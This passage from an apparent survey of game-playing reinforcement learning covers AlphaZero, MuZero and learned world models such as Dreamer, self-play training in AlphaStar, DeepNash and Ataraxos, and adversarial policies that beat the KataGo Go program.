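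In one of these ideas, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a long-term advantage. In an example position, AlphaZero, playing White, attacks with a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later trade the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same trade would lose.

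Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because so few people took part. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out. Even so, the study is evidence that people can learn some of what self-play discovers, and that AlphaZero's strength doesn't come only from calculating faster than people.

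### How general was the method?

DeepMind described AlphaZero as a general-purpose algorithm that learned *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. The same learning procedure worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each game had its own network, so the network trained on chess could not play the other two.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the programs were far from blank slates because their designers had built in the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. The designers also used convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns at every location, so the network does not have to relearn a shape for each part of the board. The choice to use symmetries in AlphaGo Zero but not in chess also required some knowledge of both games.

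Marcus compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which learned from the pixels and the score, without built-in rules or tree search. He assumed, without test results to confirm it, that this system could not have mastered Go unchanged. He concluded that the board-game programs owed part of their success to their built-in rules and tree search.

He also pointed out that a person who knows Go can switch to a board of a different size, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game. AlphaZero would probably need retraining. In his view, its success justified confidence only about "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games".

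The DeepMind papers came out before Marcus's article but already answer much of it. Both list the knowledge that the designers built in, including the rules and the grid. When Silver and colleagues claimed to use no human knowledge, they meant none beyond the items on their list. They also wrote that AlphaGo Zero's method applied most directly to zero-sum games in which both players can see the full state of the game.

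Silver and colleagues also used AlphaZero to test whether the method depended on features particular to Go. Convolution suits Go because the same rules apply at every point and stones affect their neighbours. It suits chess less well, because a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still achieved superhuman results in chess, without using symmetries. Replacing the network's board-shaped output with a plain list of moves slowed training slightly but barely changed the final result, so at least some of the built-in structure was useful but not essential.

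Tree search mattered much more. Removing it from the finished AlphaGo Zero lowered the program's rating by more than 2,000 Elo points, and the network had also depended on search throughout training. The results support both DeepMind's claim that a program can reach superhuman level without human examples and Marcus's claim that it needed the right machinery to do so. Marcus also predicted that DeepMind would be unlikely to do as well if it removed more of the built-in knowledge. MuZero, which used a learned model, later tested this prediction.

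### Six conditions behind the results

Go, chess and shogi share six features that made this training possible:

1. **Exact rules to simulate.** The search can work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. A program that plans a company's prices has no such rules for how customers will respond.
2. **Full visibility.** Both players see the whole board, so the network can judge a position without guessing at hidden information. In poker, the value of a bet depends on cards the player cannot see and on what the opponents believe.
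3. **Two players with opposed interests.** The search's change of sign between players works only if whatever helps one hurts the other equally. This fails with three players, or with two who can both gain by cooperating.
4. **A modest set of discrete actions.** The network has 362 move outputs in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi. A robot arm can move by any amount in many directions, so its actions do not form a list.
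5. **An exact final score.** Every training game ends with a result that a computer can determine. Even Go needed some care here, because the usual human scoring rules don't give a clear result if play stops before the players have settled their borders. DeepMind used a version of the rules that a program can apply to any final position.
6. **Unlimited free restarts.** AlphaZero could lose millions of chess games in a few hours at no cost beyond the computing time. A doctor cannot undo a failed treatment by starting again.

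## Planning when the rules are unknown

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out each new position, list the legal moves and score finished games. A program that plays a video game or controls a robot usually has no such rules. It receives an image, acts, and receives the next image. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the rules with a *learned model*, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions.

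### How MuZero's model works

MuZero has three functions, and training adjusts all of them together:

1. The **representation function** h turns recent observations into a block of numbers, the hidden state s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari video games, the input is the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
2. The **dynamics function** g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
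3. The **prediction function** f takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). AlphaZero's network does the same for a real position.

The search starts from s⁰ and applies g wherever AlphaZero would use the rules to make a move. It also adds up the rewards g predicts, because Atari games give points throughout, not only at the end.

MuZero gets the legal moves from the environment for the current position, but not for positions deeper in the search tree, where it may consider any move. In practice, the prediction function f soon gives illegal moves almost no probability, because they never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also continue past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so f learns to keep predicting the final result.

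For each training example, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and the five actions that followed it. The representation function encodes the position, and g then applies the five actions in turn without receiving any of the later observations. This is called unrolling the model. At each step k, the loss compares the predictions with what happened in the game:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖².

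Here u is the reward the agent received, π is the distribution of search visits and z is the value target. In board games, z is the final result and there are no earlier rewards to predict. Atari games can last 30 minutes, so for them z is the sum of the next ten rewards and the search's value estimate for the position ten steps later, all discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step.

If the players in the seven-counter game remove one, two, one, two and one counters, the model receives the number seven and those five moves. It must predict the winner and the search's preferred move at every stage without being given the intermediate pile sizes of six, four, three and one. Its hidden state therefore has to contain some substitute for the count.

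### Why the model does not reconstruct what it sees

Many earlier learned models predicted the next image, so they used capacity on the many details irrelevant to choosing an action. MuZero's loss has no term for predicting the image, and its hidden state need not resemble the real board or screen.

Perfect play in the counter game means leaving a multiple of three, so a model could keep only the remainder after dividing the pile by three. Taking one counter from a pile with remainder 1 leaves remainder 0, whether the pile held four counters or seven. This model discards the size of the pile but still gives the right winner and the right move.

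Researchers call such a model value-equivalent if it gives the same values as the real environment for a chosen set of policies. The remainder model is value-equivalent for perfect players but not for players who flip a coin, because four and seven counters, which leave the same remainder, are then worth 5/8 and 33/64. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models qualify as the set of policies and value functions they must get right grows, until only the true environment remains. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss for the policy that gathered the data.

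That guarantee covers only the policy that gathered the data, whereas search is meant to find a better one. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters with 80 trained agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The more a policy differed from the one that gathered the data, the worse the model predicted its value. The network's prior, which steers the search towards moves it already favours, reduced the harm by keeping the search where the model was more accurate, but it also makes the search less likely to find a very different and better strategy. Search still produced substantially better play than the policy network alone in all three environments, though He and colleagues note that the value network may account for part of the improvement.

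### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester's play is 100%. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with the best programs of the time, which were model-free: they learned values or policies without a model of the environment.

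| Program | Frames of play per game | Median over games | Mean over games |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

At 60 frames per second, 20 billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play, and 200 million is about 39 days. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. To check that the gain did not come from the network's design, the team trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard model-free method. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

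MuZero failed completely in some games, which the averages do not show. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, probably because the game's first points come only after a long series of correct actions, and a model trained on the agent's own play cannot learn to predict rewards the agent never reaches.

These results count against Marcus's prediction about removing built-in knowledge. MuZero removed one of the largest items on his list, the rules used in the search, and lost no strength. The designers still supplied some knowledge by choosing how to encode each game's moves and by giving the chess network the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws. MuZero also needed an environment that could run enormous numbers of games with little compute. DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to generate self-play for each board game.

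### How errors grow with search depth

The rules of chess are as exact fifty moves ahead as they are one move ahead. A learned model feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors can build up. Suppose a model predicts a ball's position one step ahead to within 1 cm, and that shifting the starting position by 1 cm shifts the model's next prediction by at most L cm. After two steps the error can be L + 1 cm, because the model carries the first error forward and adds a new one. After H steps, with a one-step error of ε, it is at most

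ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

| Steps ahead | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 5 | 1.9 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 10 | 2.0 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 2.0 cm | 20 cm | 187 cm |

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this kind. It is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel.

Search adds a second problem. It picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose plans that the model overestimates. If 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 0.25. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem model exploitation. An agent that can act in the real environment will try the plan, see it fail and train on the result, but an agent that learns only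 from recordings can't correct the model this way.

MuZero limits these errors in two ways. It uses a value estimate instead of simulating the rest of the game, so the search does not have to go very deep. It also takes only the first action of its plan, observes the result and searches again from a newly encoded position. In the ball example, this returns the error to the top row of the table after every action.

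MuZero Reanalyze makes better use of old data by searching recorded positions again with its latest network. The recorded actions and rewards are still accurate, but the stored search results came from a weaker network. The new search results serve as policy targets in 80% of training updates. This allows more training per frame of real play, but it adds no information about situations the agent never visited.

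How much the remaining error matters depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go program up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and it still played as well as AlphaZero did using the exact rules. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. They tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model.

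### Chance events

MuZero's dynamics function gives exactly one next state for each action. In a game where the player places a bet, a coin lands, and the player wins by naming the side showing, anyone can win every time. But in MuZero's model, heads and tails have to share a single next state, so the search must choose one answer for both and predicts a win only half the time.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) addressed this with Stochastic MuZero, which divides each step in two. The agent's action first leads to an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon position after a player's move but before the next dice roll. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The model needs two more functions, one that computes the afterstate and one that predicts its value and the probability of each outcome. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty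 in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains for the closely related Stochastic AlphaZero, the search tree alternates between the agent's decisions, where the search picks promising actions, and chance events, where it samples outcomes according to their predicted probabilities. Sampling these outcomes keeps the search from planning as if the agent could choose its dice rolls.

The model also has to learn what the chance outcomes are. Stochastic MuZero learns to assign each outcome a code from a fixed list. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) had already used this approach to beat an offline version of MuZero at chess when the opponent was treated as part of the environment. Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best existing programs in backgammon and the sliding-tile game 2048, and it played Go as well as the original MuZero. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022)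 puts Stochastic MuZero's average score in 2048 at about 510,000 points.

### Learning from two hours of play

A robot cannot practically collect ten years of play per game. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games, and MuZero does poorly on it. Ye, Liu and colleagues made three changes to MuZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) and named the result EfficientZero.

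The first change gives the model more to learn from. Rewards in many games are rare, and early value estimates are noisy. EfficientZero therefore also trains the model to predict a next hidden state that matches the encoding of the actual next screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to fit at every step without requiring it to reconstruct the screen.

EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over several steps directly, which avoids adding up separate errors for each frame. This helps when the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to predict the frame in which the point is lost. The third change corrects for old data. The rewards in an old game come from a weaker policy's actions, so the value target uses recorded rewards for the first steps and then an estimate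 from the current model.

EfficientZero reached a mean of 194% of the human score and a median of 109%, so it played at roughly human level or below on half the games. DQN, DeepMind's earlier model-free Atari program, had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data. The developers of Dreamer, a rival system, note that EfficientZero resets levels early to make its data more varied, which complicates comparisons.

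### Training a policy in imagined sequences

MuZero uses its model to search before each action, while the Dreamer programs use theirs to generate simulated experience for training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) described the third version, DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a later account, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025).

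DreamerV3 starts from a moment in its recorded experience and runs its policy inside the model for 16 steps. The model predicts the reward at each step, and a value network called the critic estimates the rewards that would follow the last one. Training makes an imagined action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if the return was lower. When the agent acts in the real environment, it uses the policy directly, without looking ahead. It adds the new experience to the model's training data, and the process repeats.

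Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 trains its model to reconstruct the images it receives. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depended more on reconstruction than on predicting rewards and values. MuZero worked without reconstructing images when it had billions of frames, but this finding and EfficientZero's first change suggest that rewards and values alone give a model too little to learn from when it has less experience.

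DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. The best known is collecting a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world. The player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, from wood to iron tools to the diamond. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025). Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million training steps, without human examples or a hand-designed curriculum. Those steps equal about 58 days of game time and took nine days on one graphics processor. The result does not show that an agent could find a diamond in every game. The environment also made the task easier by letting the agent break blocks without holding down a key for a long time.

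### Learning from recordings alone

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that trained without interacting with the real environment. It learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors, recorded as video, key presses and mouse movements. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside its learned world model. A penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from the imitated one, which also kept the agent nearer to situations the recordings covered.

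The team tested the agent in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of them and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. An imitator built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text, and trained on the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11%. Reinforcement learning inside Dreamer 4's world model also improved on the agent's own imitation stage, with larger gains for harder items.

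Dreamer 4 blurs the distinction between learning from a dataset and learning from interaction. Its recordings are fixed, but its policy trains on sequences that follow from its own actions. The policy can therefore make mistakes and practise recovering from them, as in DAgger. Because it has a reward, it can also learn to outperform the people it first imitated.

However, Dreamer 4's model predicts the consequences of the agent's actions during imagined practice. If nobody in the recordings tried an action, the prediction is a guess, and further imagined practice will not correct it if it is wrong. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues about continuous actions relies on the same lack of data about untried actions. Dreamer 4 also learned from 106 days of recorded human play, which is more experience than DreamerV3 generated for itself, though the two agents used different controls.

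Most of those recordings could probably have been plain video. With key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. It also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game where it had seen only video. This matters for robots because there is far more video of people doing things than recordings of the exact motor commands.

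### Where learned models still fail

Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which often filled in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, so a place may change if the player looks away for longer, and inventory items sometimes turn into other items. Video models that cover more varied scenes, such as Genie 3, still had trouble with the exact physics of objects. The team also trained Dreamer 4's model on robot video, and people could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl. This tested the model's predictions, but not whether a policy trained in it would work on a real robot.

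Researchers also disagree about how far ahead an agent should imagine. Short imagined sequences limit the build-up of error, and *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes making them shorter wherever the model is less accurate. But a short sequence relies heavily on the value estimate at its end, because later rewards still matter. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 per step, a reward just beyond 16 steps keeps 95% of its weight. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that when an agent has only recordings, short sequences often end in states whose values were never trained directly, and the agent overestimates those values.

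Its alternative is to imagine much further ahead and stop when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. At a discount of 0.997, the weight of the final estimate falls to 5% after about 1,000 steps. Over that many steps, even the ball model with L = 1 could be wrong by 10 metres, so the method depends on knowing when to stop. A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree, but models trained on the same recordings can all make the same wrong prediction.

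## When playing against oneself works and when it fails

The programs that mastered Go, chess and shogi learned by playing copies of themselves. In other games this can fail. A learner may beat its previous version again and again without getting any better overall, or it may learn to cooperate only with its own copies.

### Why an equal opponent helps

A learner gains little from a game whose result was nearly certain beforehand. Suppose it finds a change in policy worth 100 Elo points. Against an equal opponent, the change raises its chance of winning from 50% to 64%. Against an opponent 800 points stronger, the change raises that chance from 1.0% to 1.7%, and the learner needs nearly twenty times as many games to tell the improvement from luck. Games against an opponent 800 points weaker are just as uninformative. In self-play, the opponent is a copy that improves whenever the learner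 does, so the learner wins about half its games at every level of skill, averaged over moving first and second.

A game between equally matched players is useful for training only if one of them wins. In Go, even two beginners who play at random fill the board, and one of them wins under the rules. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, each player has to find and capture the other's base on a map that is mostly hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that an untrained policy rarely captures a base by chance, so its games contain almost no wins to learn from. They began training with the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 cells. The agent moved to the next stage once it won 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random.

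### What zero-sum games guarantee

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *minimax value*. One player has a strategy that earns at least this score on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that prevents the player from averaging more. These two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3.

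The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more than the minimax value the best possible opponent can win against it. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every game. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0, but in this game it only breaks even against weak opponents, such as someone who always plays rock. In larger games, opponents can make outright mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy usually profits from those without needing to detect them.

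The guarantee holds only if the game has two players and is zero-sum. With three players, two can combine against the third, and no strategy protects the third player from this. With two players who can both gain, there may be several equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria may do badly against each other. For example, two drivers meeting on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if each follows a different rule. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy from one equilibrium earns the minimax value against a strategy from any other, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds.

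### Cycling in rock-paper-scissors

Self-play may fail to find a safe strategy even when one exists. Suppose a learner starts with rock and repeatedly switches to the best response to its latest policy. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so testing them against each other would show steady improvement, even though exploitability stays at 1.

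Fictitious play, a method from 1951, has the learner respond to the average of all its past choices instead of the latest one. After rock, it plays paper. The average is then half rock and half paper, and paper is again the best response, since it beats rock and draws with paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the learner breaks such ties by switching, it plays scissors three times, then rock three times, paper three times, and so on.

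| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.17 |
| 96 | 32.3% | 33.3% | 34.4% | 0.01 |

The averages approach one third each, and the amount an opponent can gain shrinks towards zero. This happens in all two-player zero-sum games, but only for the average. The learner's latest choice is still a single predictable move, so to play safely it has to choose at random from all its past moves. In a large game, this requires storing many old networks or training another network to imitate their average.

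AlphaZero did neither of these things and still reached superhuman strength. One reason is that Go and chess hide nothing from the players, so some strategy that never randomises is optimal. Another is that a player who beats strong opponents in these games usually beats weaker ones too. Rock-paper-scissors lacks this property, which is called transitivity. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, but the paper's own experiments found an exception.

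### Training against a population

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replaces the plain average with a chosen mixture. It keeps a population of trained policies and measures how often each policy beats each of the others. The results define a small zero-sum game in which each move is a choice of policy, and PSRO computes that game's Nash equilibrium. It then trains a new policy to beat the equilibrium mixture, adds it to the population and repeats.

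In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with only rock, it first adds paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so PSRO adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is to play each one third of the time, and no policy can beat that on average, so PSRO stops after adding two policies. In a large game, each addition requires a full training run, and the new policy is only an approximate best response.

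AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate population. Players of StarCraft II build an economy and direct hundreds of units in real time, and they cannot see most of what their opponent is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put the number of possible actions at each step at about 10²⁶. They trained a *league* containing three types of agent:

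- **Main agents** are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They play against each other and against past versions of everyone in the league, and they meet the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- **Main exploiters** play only against the current main agents. They look for weaknesses in them, and do not have to play well against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** play against past versions of the whole league and look for weaknesses that all its members share.

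DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier starting point so that they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining old ones. Players often build a wall across the entrance to their base, and an exploiter was likely to sneak through any gap in AlphaStar's. In Rock Paper Shotgun's interview *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals credited the exploiters in particular with teaching AlphaStar to build the wall properly.

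Simplified training runs, with one map and one pair of factions, compared different choices of opponent. Plain self-play produced a rating of 1,519 Elo, almost as high as the 1,540 from an even mix of self-play and games against past versions. But it forgot more, winning an average of 46% of games against whichever past version was hardest for it, compared with about 70% for the methods that used past opponents. A policy can therefore have a high rating and still lose to opponents it used to beat. Adding both types of exploiter to the mix raised the main agent's rating to 1,824.

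### AlphaStar's human replays and OpenAI Five's rewards

A league supplies varied opponents but does not solve the exploration problem. Suppose an AlphaStar agent has learned to fight with ground units. Building air units would at first make it play worse, because it doesn't know how to use them, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct decisions needed to use them well.

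DeepMind used human games to address this. AlphaStar first learned to imitate the players in 971,000 replays (*AI in Human-computer Gaming*, 2021), and this stage alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalized the agents when their choices moved away from those of the imitation policy. In some games, it also rewarded them for following a strategy sampled from human data, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. In the simplified tests, an agent trained without human data reached only 149 Elo, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent.

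The full league trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 TPUs, for 44 days. The final versions ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server and reached Grandmaster, its highest level, with all three factions. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that because the agents played under anonymous accounts, the matches did not measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who played it repeatedly to look for weaknesses.

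OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, needed other kinds of help. According to Straka and colleagues, it reached superhuman strength without human demonstrations, but it trained against a pool of its past versions as well as its current policy. Its designers also wrote rewards for intermediate progress, so the agent did not have to learn only from the final result. Through these rewards, human knowledge of the game still influenced the training.

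### Regularisation instead of a population

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The players see where the opposing pieces are but not what they are. A player who always puts the flag in the same corner or always attacks with strong pieces reveals which pieces those are, so good play has to be partly random. The opponent has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for the search methods that worked in poker, where a player has only about a thousand possible pairs of cards.

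Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game through self-play without search or human examples. It deals with cycling by changing the reward. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy and gains when its opponent does so:

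reward = r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′)/π′_ref(a′)).

Here r is the game's own reward, and π(a) and π_ref(a) are the probabilities that the player's current and reference policies give to the chosen action a. The primed terms are the opponent's, and η sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pulls a circling policy inwards until it settles at a point. This point is not yet the equilibrium of the real game, so DeepNash makes it the new reference policy and repeats the process.

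Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If both players' reference policy is to show heads 99.9% of the time and η is 0.2, the first round of training settles with the first player showing heads 90% of the time and the second 26%. The same formula gives about 47% and 39% in the second round and 48% and 50% in the third. Unlike fictitious play, this method brings the latest policy itself to the equilibrium, so the old ones don't need to be kept.

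At full scale, DeepNash needed additional fixes because its network gave every action, including blunders, at least a small probability. Perolat and colleagues trained it to drop very unlikely actions and filtered out the remaining obvious mistakes during play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and placed third in its rankings.

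*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, a later program that takes the same general approach further. It uses strong regularisation and large updates early in training and reduces both as it improves. It also searches before each move. A second network, trained on self-play games, generates likely identities for the hidden pieces, and the program plays out its options against several of these possibilities.

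Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for weaknesses and could have exploited any he found repeatedly. This was a harder test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games, although one person playing 20 games can try only a few ideas.

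### How much of the machinery is necessary?

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a policy for the game Generals.io to imitate strong players, using 16,320 games. They then added one component at a time and played 2,000 games between each pair of versions. The version trained with self-play beat the imitation-only version in 69% of games, but it developed an aggressive style that experienced players could defend against. Adding a reward for gaining land, armies and castles produced a version that beat the self-play one in 72% of games. The next version, trained against its three most recent predecessors, beat the version with the added reward in 70% of games. The final agent entered the top 25 on the public leaderboard but won only about 10% of its games against the top five players.

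Straka and colleagues succeeded with plain self-play in 2026, although these earlier results had seemed to show that it was not enough. They dropped the imitation, the extra rewards and the population. Their new agent started from random parameters, played only against its current self and was rewarded only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial. It beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67 and another top player by 32 to 18.

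Besides the gradual increase in distance between the bases, the new agent had help from a training bonus for keeping its policy varied, which discouraged it from settling early on a narrow strategy. The version that played in public used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. After the first few thousand rounds, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every test, by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network retains responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets. This resembles the averaging in fictitious play, although averaging parameters differs from choosing at random among old policies.

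More training probably explains much of the difference between the two agents. The earlier one had 36 hours of self-play on one graphics processor. The later one had the equivalent of 28 days on one processor, with a far faster simulator and a different type of network. In a controlled test, hand-designed rewards still gave a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours, but only 90 after 48 hours. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to keep shrinking with longer training, but their experiments did not run long enough to confirm this.

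| Program | Human examples | Opponents during training | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Starting policy, penalty and strategy rewards | Current and past agents, exploiters | None comparable |
| OpenAI Five | None | Current and past versions | Hand-designed rewards |
| DeepNash | None | Current version | Regularised reward, removal of unlikely moves |
| Ataraxos | None | Current version | Regularisation that fades, search with guesses about hidden pieces |
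| Generals.io agent, 2026 | None | Current version | Easier starting positions, variety bonus, averaged parameters |

The later programs needed only simpler training, which supports the view that good tuning can replace much of population-based training. Straka and colleagues cite a study by Rudolph and colleagues that reached the same conclusion on standard small games with hidden information, where exploitability can be measured. But none of these results shows that plain self-play from scratch would master StarCraft II, which is a much larger game than Generals.io. The public matches also measured how often the programs beat people, not how badly they could lose to an opponent trained to exploit them.

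### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by a method similar to AlphaZero's. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random parameters and first faced older, weaker versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a superhuman program.

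The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. It won by setting up an unusual pattern in which KataGo failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was in danger, rather than by playing Go well. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though KataGo beats human professionals. The adversary, KataGo and humans therefore form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, at a level of skill where Go was supposed to have almost no such cycles.

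The adversary that beat KataGo also won some games against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several of these programs consistently. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions based on the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table gives the results for each defended program against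 adversaries trained specifically to beat it.

| Defence | Simulations per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The first defended version never lost to the original adversary, and new attacks took more effort to find. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. But the defended programs had learned to answer particular examples without learning the general idea. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring pattern, and people found these no harder to handle than the original.

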